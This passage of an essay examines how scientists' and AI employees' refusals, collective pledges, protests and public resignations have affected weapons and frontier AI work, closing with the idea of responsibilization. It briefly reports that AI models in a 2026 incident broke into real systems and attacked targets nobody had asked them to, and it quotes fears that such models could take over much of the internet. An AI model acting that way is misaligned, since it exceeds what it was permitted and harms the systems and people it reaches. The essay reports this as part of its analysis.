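No refusal described here stopped or measurably delayed a weapon that a government had decided to fund. The record may understate the effect of refusal, though, because scientists who noticed a dangerous possibility and never told their governments left nothing for historians to find. Rotblat probably had more influence in 1939, when he proposed the work to Chadwick, than in 1944. But if he had kept quiet, Britain would still have had a bomb project before long, because Frisch and Rudolf Peierls independently made the case for a bomb a few months later. Most of these decisions were made individually, unlike the organised boycott of missile-defence research in the 1980s.

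The Heisenberg legend was useful to people who had taken part. If the German physicists had refused to build a bomb, they were morally better than the Americans who had built one, and nobody needed to ask why they had worked for Hitler's army at all. Weizsäcker drew this contrast at Farm Hall, within days or weeks of Hiroshima. Sime finds in *Otto Hahn und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* that Hahn, a non-Nazi who had behaved decently during the dictatorship, similarly misrepresented his institute's wartime work afterwards and vouched for colleagues whom the Allies were investigating.

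Meitner would not accept this from him. According to Scientific American, she insisted in letters to Hahn and others that people who had kept silent shared responsibility for what Germany had done, even if they had never joined the Nazi Party. She thought helping a few victims did not make up for working for the regime without protest.

Rotblat's legend can also serve as an excuse, though a less obvious one. Watkins calls the refusers "secular saints", and most people don't feel obliged to live like saints. The fuller story is an easier example to follow. Rotblat worked on the bomb for five years, stayed for months after his doubts had grown serious, and left when it also suited his superiors. He admitted in 1985 that he could not promise to behave differently if the same situation came up again.

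An employee who stays at an AI company to restrain it may later claim that she held the project back from inside, as Jungk claimed Heisenberg had done. Others will have no reason to believe her if she first says so after a disaster. She can make the claim checkable by writing down now what she would refuse to do and giving a copy to someone outside the company.

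## Collective refusal: when employees act together

Suppose a frontier AI company has 40 engineers who can run its largest training jobs. The project needs 30 of them, and the company can hire 15 qualified outsiders within three months. If one engineer refuses to continue, the project carries on without her. It also carries on if 25 refuse, because the company can replace 15 and manage without the other 10. If 26 refuse, the project stops until the company can train more people, even though each of them is right that the company could replace her.

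In a collective refusal, many workers coordinate to decline a task or threaten to leave. This uses up the available replacements and makes refusing safer for each worker. If the company can do without only five engineers, five refusers may all lose their jobs, while 26 refusers each face a risk of about one in five. Starting is the hard part, because the first engineer to refuse runs the greatest risk and achieves nothing unless others follow.

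### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives the standard account of how collective action starts or fails. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before she will, which is the point at which she begins to see more benefit than harm in joining. Granovetter writes mostly about riots, but he also applies the model to strikes, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, an engineer whose visa depends on her job would probably have a higher threshold than a colleague who has already sold his shares.

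Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

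In general, if *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people who have joined by time *t*, the proportion at the next step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The same fragility appears with more realistic thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centred on 25. If their standard deviation (how widely they vary) is 12, about four people act, but if it is 13, practically everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both groups, but the second has a few more people willing to act early.

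A group can want something badly and still do nothing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone would act if just one other person did, but nobody will go first, so they all wait. Macy and Evtushenko also found that the model exaggerates how much depends on one person. When they let people sometimes act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, the lack of one person willing to act at a particular point usually no longer stopped the rest.

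People can respond only to refusals they know about. Rotblat agreed to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, so a colleague with a threshold of 1 would have gone on waiting. Public commitment solves this problem, and conditional commitment can do more. Suppose each person in Granovetter's second crowd privately tells an organiser how many others would have to join. Nobody's threshold is above 99, so if all 100 act at once, everyone's threshold is met, even though nobody has the threshold of 1 needed for them to join one after another. The Anthropic employee who would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs reasoned the same way could sign such a pledge without taking the first step alone.

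Thresholds are fixed in the model, but employers can change them. They can make joining riskier by dismissing organisers or by granting shares that vest later, and they can make it harder for employees to find out how many colleagues share their objections.

### The boycott of missile-defence research

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to build defences, partly in space, that would make nuclear missiles useless. Two years later its managers began offering grants to university scientists. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that the managers said being able to name a researcher at MIT would give them "something real to sell" to Congress.

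Lisbeth Gronlund, then a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, led a campaign there against taking money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and physicists at the University of Illinois joined in. Signers of the resulting pledge promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said they hoped to persuade Congress to stop supporting the program. The Harvard Crimson (1985) reported that by October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By May 1986 the signers included 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

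Professors gave up fairly little by signing the pledge, since they lost only the chance of a grant and kept their university salaries. They did take some risk, because a senior Pentagon official had told the Senate that he didn't want department money, even for basic research, to go to outspoken opponents of the department's aims. People at government and industrial laboratories had much more to lose. They had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Their own petition therefore only asked Congress to limit the program.

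The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. An SDI official replied that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed and that very little SDI work was basic research. Congress more than doubled the program's funding, from $1.62 billion in fiscal 1985 to $3.53 billion in fiscal 1987, as Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) reported.

The pledge may have worked better as a message to Congress. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the work could have turned down the money silently. By refusing publicly, the signers denied SDI's managers the academic endorsement they wanted. Congress gave the program $901 million less than the administration wanted for 1986 and nearly $1.9 billion less for 1987. Gronlund believes that expert opposition weakened the program politically before President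 Clinton cancelled it in 1993.

She helped start the boycott, so she is hardly a neutral judge. The pledge was also only one of several pressures. Physicists published technical criticisms, including an authoritative study by the American Physical Society in 1987. Congress was worried about cost, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time Clinton took office. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the boycott helped make doubts about SDI respectable and hard to ignore.

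### Project Maven and its aftermath

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter in April 2018 telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google then published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons.

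Only about 5 percent of Google's staff had signed, but the company could afford to give them what they wanted. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept (2018) found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that was less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Losing many skilled engineers to competitors could easily have cost more.

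The protest may have delayed Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued it without Google. In May 2024 the data company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, which had grown out of the project, to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

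In February 2025, Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives justified this by saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In April 2026, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. More than 600 employees had petitioned Pichai against it, a far smaller share of the workforce than in 2018. Alex Turner, who had tried and failed to change the policy from inside, recalls senior managers insisting that Google wouldn't sign.

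By then refusing had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by telling the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, as Fortune (2026) reported. Google's managers could see what had happened to Anthropic and could expect competitors to take any work they turned down.

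In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind tried a more durable form of organisation when members of the Communication Workers Union there voted to seek recognition from the company. The vote was 98 percent in favour, but only union members took part, so it is little evidence of what other staff thought. Their demands included a commitment not to develop weapons, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a right to abstain from work that violates their moral beliefs. That right would let employees refuse a task without risking their jobs, which would lower their thresholds for joining a refusal.

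Others resigned, including Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned on 20 October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

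Liguori had spent months trying to persuade her colleagues. She wrote to her team asking to discuss the Israeli contract at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that when she posted news articles in internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule on aggressive language. Whatever its purpose, the rule made it harder for employees to learn who agreed with them. Liguori told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from inside, but the mental toll had become too great. She also discussed unions as a means of dissent in an interview for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

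A current employee told the BBC that many motivated people might leave, but a "pipeline" of people early in their careers could fill their posts. Resignations spread over months give a company time to replace each person before the next one leaves.

The October resignations didn't end the military contracts, but they were followed by a small concession. Liguori had spoken publicly even though her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. About two weeks later, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This helps collective action because former employees can now say why they left without fearing a lawsuit.

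### The revolt that brought back Sam Altman

The most effective threat by AI employees so far was over the firing of a chief executive, not over dangerous work. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and the staff got most of what they had asked for, though one director, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

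With 97 percent of OpenAI's staff threatening to leave, the board had no way to replace them. The signers also risked little, because Microsoft had promised them all jobs and other companies were trying to recruit them. Once several hundred people had signed, it probably took more courage not to sign. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

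Besides the employees' letter, the board faced pressure from investors, who were considering legal action, and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which supported Altman. Nobody can say whether the employees would have won without that added pressure, or how many would actually have left.

The employees said the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, so many of them may have thought they were protecting it. But the board belonged to a non-profit whose stated purpose was to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, and its power to dismiss the chief executive was one of the few formal checks on the company. Ilya Sutskever had helped remove Altman, then signed the letter. In May 2026 he testified that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to "any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).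 His testimony shows that one of the people best placed to judge thought the staff had restored the wrong leader. But Sutskever ran a competing company by then, and his testimony doesn't prove that Altman's return made a catastrophe more likely.

Employees can use the same power against a cautious board or a reckless one. If OpenAI's directors had fired Altman to stop a dangerous training run, the staff could have sent the same letter.

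Employees who want to stop dangerous work would also find it harder to repeat this success. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because the signers could go on doing the same research for a new employer. People who want the research to stop can't rely on a similar offer from a rival. They would need savings, a strike fund or jobs outside capabilities work.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

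The signers wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet or threaten to withhold any work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026).

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the employees' statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. An employee takes almost no risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of what people at these companies believe, but not of how many would refuse an order.

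John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing anyway. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, a worried researcher might have thought that her counterparts at other companies were happy to race. Now they can all see who signed. That could lower their thresholds for joining a later, riskier step, though nobody has yet tested whether it has.

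The Google protests could at best change what Google did. The statement is instead addressed to the US government, which could bind all the American companies at once. But the statement's signers attached no threat, so they depend on officials finding the request persuasive.

### When someone else can supply the work

Employees have the most power when their employer needs them urgently and can meet their demand without losing much. OpenAI's board faced losing nearly all the company's employees within days. In 2018, Google could give up Maven with little effect on its revenue. In 2026, by contrast, Google faced a smaller protest against a contract that its rivals had already accepted.

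Employees can win a concession from their employer without preventing the work. Google's employees got Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). If the staff of each company independently had a 50 percent chance of forcing it to withdraw, the chance that all eight would withdraw would be 1 in 256. Even if each staff had a 90 percent chance, the chance of all eight withdrawing would be only 43 percent.

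In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent. A victory at one company would encourage employees elsewhere, just as the SDI pledge spread from two campuses to dozens. But the Pentagon could offer more money to the companies that remained.

A joint refusal is more promising at frontier AI companies than it was for Maven, because fewer companies can train a frontier model than can sell software to the Pentagon. They also depend on a small number of specialists, at least until AI can do most of the specialists' work. But if the staff of only one company refused, its rivals would gain the lead, and the danger might hardly change. A conditional pledge could avoid this by taking effect only once, say, half the technical staff at each leading American company had signed. Covering the whole frontier would also require researchers at Chinese companies to join, or their government to agree to a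 pause.

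## Public resignation: what departures from AI companies have changed

Most researchers who object to their company's work will never persuade enough colleagues to join them in refusing to do it. They can still resign on their own and publicly explain why, as several have. Such a resignation might lower catastrophic risk in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

A resignation can have an effect in three ways. First, the company has one researcher fewer, which slows the dangerous work. We would then expect to see a late model or an abandoned project. Second, the person who leaves can tell outsiders something they didn't know, and somebody can act on it. A particular rule or practice should then change soon afterwards. Third, a resignation can draw public attention to a danger that people could have read about years earlier. This should show up in what voters, officials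 and executives do next. A large audience alone is not enough evidence of an effect, because people can read a warning and carry on as before.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had and were racing anyway. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), he also wrote that AI executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but admit their fear in private.

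A week later Coxon took questions on X, and *Business Insider* reported his answers. He said that Anthropic's leaders justified pushing the frontier by its consequences, and that this was a mistake because you shouldn't join a race even if it can't be avoided. He accused Anthropic of doing much to start the race towards self-improving AI, precisely because its leaders thought that race was inevitable. He also thought they distrusted the Chinese and American governments so much that they had given up on negotiation.

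Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares after only four months at the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios. Because he gave up shares in a company about to go public, it is hard to dismiss his talk of extinction as a way of making AI sound impressive to investors, as people often do with such warnings.

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within a day or so and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, explained his resignation in a May 2024 post that had 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), gave Coxon's view count as the number of people he reached. This overstates his audience because X counts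 a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views.

People still working at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger and wrote that the company had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

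Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, while a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wanted companies to slow down without stopping. Amodei warned that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of the technology. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

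### Whether Coxon disclosed anything

Several journalists complained that Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he disclosed only what was already public about their practices. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the fear he caused to lead to terrible policy. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and examples of executives ignoring a warning, so that regulators would have something to act on.

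The critics are right about the facts. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure would force it to cut corners later. But his main complaint was about a race that the companies openly admit they are in, so it didn't depend on hidden misconduct. Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, because other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to bring proof.

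In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from staff still at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. An employee who confirms a damaging claim about her employer is more believable than a critic who has left, because she has reasons to deny it. The resignation led people who stayed to speak out, as departures had in East Germany.

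Even so, Hubinger and Marks told the public little that a careful reader couldn't already have found. Joe Carlsmith had published a similar view of the danger when he joined Anthropic in 2025. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. If Coxon's resignation mattered, it was almost entirely because of the public attention it drew.

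It is unclear why Coxon got so much attention. Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of Americans in one poll opposed building them quickly. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. paddo gives more weight to the replies from inside Anthropic, and reports that *The Wall Street Journal* had an interview with Coxon ready 18 minutes before his first post. Planned publicity doesn't discredit him, but it means the post didn't spread entirely by itself.

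All of these explanations may be partly true, and none depends much on the content of the warning, which others had been giving for years. A researcher considering a public resignation therefore can't expect an audience like Coxon's. Most such posts reach far fewer people, and she can't control when the public is ready to listen.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo had a much smaller audience than Coxon but achieved a clearer result. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AI as capable as people. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested shares.

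Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit terms in Vox. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

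This is good evidence that disclosure worked. The document contained a provision that most people thought indefensible, and OpenAI changed that provision within days. It was also easier for OpenAI to give way because the change delayed no model.

Other people contributed to what Kokotajlo achieved. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in the same week as Piper's article, which made reporters wonder why people who left the company said so little. Other former employees gave Piper documents. OpenAI's current staff were also upset, and the company needed to keep them. But if nobody had refused to sign, nobody would have been free to describe the agreement.

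The new terms reduced the financial risk of speaking out for later employees, though they did not make any model safer. Coxon still held OpenAI shares in 2026 when he accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Under the old terms, he might have had to give up the shares to do so. Google DeepMind made a similar concession after the resignations there in October 2026.

Kokotajlo also did more after leaving OpenAI than make one disclosure. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Like Joseph Rotblat, he probably had more influence through what he did after leaving than by withholding his work.

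### Three departures in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from AI companies for different reasons, though news stories often group them together. Only Sharma wrote about anything like a general catastrophe.

Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards research in February, warned in a post that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI. He named no decision that Anthropic should reverse, and he planned to study poetry. The post had about a million views.

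Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this information. Her objection was specific, and she suggested other ways to pay for the service, but her concern was manipulation and privacy rather than extinction.

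Kalinowski led OpenAI's robotics hardware work and resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought the company had rushed into it without settling the limits on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human approval. OpenAI had agreed to add wording against domestic surveillance several days before she announced her departure. Both happened in March, so someone who looked only at the month might credit her with the earlier change.

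### What had already happened before Coxon resigned

Many of the steps towards caution that people might credit to Coxon were under way before he posted. The same mistake is easy to make about him because he resigned near the end of an alarming summer.

In July, about a week apart, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real computer systems during tests. Both companies paused some evaluations. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training because of it. According to Axios, he also said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* at the end of that month.

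By 2 September Anthropic had slowed some of its work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company mentioned the employees' letter and promised to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Coxon resigned two days later.

Amodei published his promised statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He wrote that two things had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the models in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such models could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic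 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

He didn't mention resignations as a reason, but that proves little, because a chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit a critic. The dates are better evidence. Six days before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had announced that it would say more and had linked this to the letter from its employees. Coxon may have affected when the essay came out or how many people read it, but the people who signed the letter, who had kept their jobs, are more likely to have influenced it.

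### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

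Coxon's resignation may have contributed to Anthropic's delay, but nothing published so far shows that it did. The company made the decision after Coxon's post, and Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause but did not rule out public pressure. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time, and its staff had been asking for ways to slow down since July. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered.

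The delay also bought less time than it appears to. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, modelled its effect, and Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that dangerous capabilities arrive later by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The median works out to about ten hours for each week of waiting. The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. If its researchers keep finding better methods while they wait, the run that starts in January can make up most of the lost time.

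Suppose, for illustration, that Coxon was responsible for a tenth of the decision. His share of the delay would be about six hours. That has some value when 8 billion lives may be at stake, but it is very small relative to the size of his audience.

The delay had value beyond its length because Anthropic meant to use the time to make the model safer. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei said the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and running models to projects such as alignment. This single management decision took far more labour away from such work than Coxon's departure, which removed one pretraining researcher whom Anthropic could replace. It also sent none of the staff to a competitor.

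Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland predicts that doing this throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. He would prefer a much longer wait, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

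Amodei believes that researchers' stated reasons can change companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This account is flattering to Anthropic, but it is plausible because employers compete hard for these recruits. If he is right, several departing researchers who name the same fault may influence managers more than one who gives a general warning. Naming a fault the company could fix, as Kokotajlo did, would also help.

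### What became of the bills

Coxon's resignation has not yet led to any law. Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development when Coxon posted, and Congress had not enacted a pause by the start of December. The British proposals were calls for action from individual politicians. At most, Coxon gave Sanders and the British politicians a larger audience for their proposals.

Kokotajlo has a slightly better claim to have influenced legislation, because California's protections for AI whistleblowers, in force since January 2026, address the problem he exposed. But the senator behind that law had introduced an AI safety bill before Kokotajlo resigned.

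At the end of November Amodei was still offering only an "early outline" of what a federal law might contain, including mandatory testing and a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build their successors. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. If Congress passes something in 2027, its supporters will probably mention Coxon. They can also cite the summer's break-ins, the anger over data centres and the companies' own requests for regulation, and it will be very difficult to tell which of these persuaded members to vote for it.

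## Responsibilization: moving responsibility from institutions to individuals

Only governments could impose the temporary ban that Jacob Coxon thought might be needed. Yet much of the argument after his resignation was about Coxon himself and what other researchers ought to do. People who accept the political claim that stressing personal choice weakens the pressure on companies and states think this attention does harm. They fear what sociologists call responsibilization, the transfer to individuals of responsibility that institutions held or ought to hold.

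### Shamir's concept

Criminologists used the term "responsibilization" in the 1990s for government campaigns that urged householders and shops to protect themselves against crime. The sociologist Ronen Shamir developed it in a 2008 article on business and morality. In his account, old-fashioned bureaucracies required clerks to follow rules and left responsibility for the consequences to the rule-makers. Newer forms of government rely on people and organisations that see themselves as moral agents and that weigh and bear the consequences of their own actions. Responsibilization is the process of getting them to see themselves this way, and it needs little force because they take on the duty willingly.

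Shamir was writing mainly about companies, which governments and campaigners had asked to accept social duties voluntarily under the name of corporate social responsibility. He argued that this strengthened the practice of governing through markets instead of undermining it. By his reasoning, a state that relies on AI companies' voluntary safety promises has responsibilized the companies. The worry about researchers is that the companies may in turn leave the problem to the consciences of their staff.

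Responsibilization gives people a duty without the power to carry it out, and it differs from both delegation and scapegoating. An executive delegates if he asks an engineer to decide whether a new model is safe to release, gives her the staff to test it and the authority to stop it, and still answers to the board for her decision. He responsibilizes his 2,000 employees if he tells them that safety is everyone's personal responsibility but keeps the decision for himself. If the model then causes harm and he fires the engineer who ran the last test, he makes her a scapegoat. Unlike a scapegoat, who takes the blame for past harm and usually protests, responsibilized employees accept a duty to prevent future harm, and many are proud of it.

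The definition of responsibilization contains a moral judgement, because an appeal to individuals counts only if an institution used to do the job or ought to be doing it. People who disagree about what companies and states owe the public will therefore disagree about whether responsibilization has happened.

### The distraction argument

The case that responsibilization makes a collective harm more likely runs as follows.

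1. People have limited attention for any problem, and many treat personal action as a substitute for policy.
2. Companies and governments gain when attention goes to personal choices, because regulation would cost them more, so they encourage it.
3. Individuals lack the power to solve the problem through their own choices.
4. So stressing personal choice weakens the pressure for policies that could solve the problem, and offers something that can't solve it instead.
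5. So stressing personal choice makes the harm more likely.

This argument is about attention, so it doesn't assume that responsibility comes in a fixed amount. Its conclusion also doesn't depend on the premise about who gains, which only explains why the emphasis on individuals arises. A campaign could distract people, or fail to, whether it is sincere or cynical. Still, much of the public argument about responsibilization concerns motives, and the usual example is an oil company.

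### BP and the carbon footprint

A person's carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas that her activities cause. The ecologist William Rees wrote about "ecological footprints" in 1992, and the phrase "carbon footprint" was in print by about 2000. BP did much to popularize the existing idea and apply it to individuals. In 2000 the company began to present itself as "Beyond Petroleum", with help from the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather. In 2004 it put a calculator online so that people could work out their own footprints, and about 278,000 people reportedly used it that year. Its 2005 advertisements asked members of the public what a carbon footprint was.

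Critics say BP promoted the carbon footprint to move the blame from oil companies to their customers. The campaign did draw attention to customers' emissions, and BP went on selling oil. But no internal document seems to have surfaced in which BP's managers describe the footprint as a way to prevent regulation. BP also supported emissions trading at the time, and its chief executive, John Browne, had publicly accepted the case for climate action in 1997.

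John Kenney, who worked on the advertisements, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2006 that he had believed in the campaign but had come to see it as mere marketing. Marketing is a less sinister purpose than blocking laws, and it also explains the advertisements, since an oil company that wants motorists to like it has reason to look concerned. In 2018 BP spent about $13 million to defeat a proposed carbon fee in Washington state, which it called badly designed. This shows that BP was willing to fight a climate policy it disliked, but it is weak evidence of what the company intended when it launched the calculator in 2004.

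An older case offers better evidence of motive. Chater and Loewenstein begin *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals* with a famous American advertisement from 1971, in which an actor in Native American costume paddles a canoe through floating rubbish. Its slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." Drinks and packaging companies had helped to found the organisation behind it, Keep America Beautiful. While paying for this message about individuals, such companies fought laws during the 1970s that would have required deposits on bottles and cost them money.

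Neither history shows that the public was distracted. Britain's parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, a few years after BP's advertisements. It might have acted sooner without them, but nobody can tell from the history alone.

### Changing the players or changing the rules

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and George Loewenstein, an economist, used to favour the kind of policy they now criticise. Behavioural scientists had persuaded governments to use "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, call this the i-frame (individual) approach, which tries to get people to do better within the existing rules. The s-frame (system) approach changes the rules, for instance by a tax or a ban.

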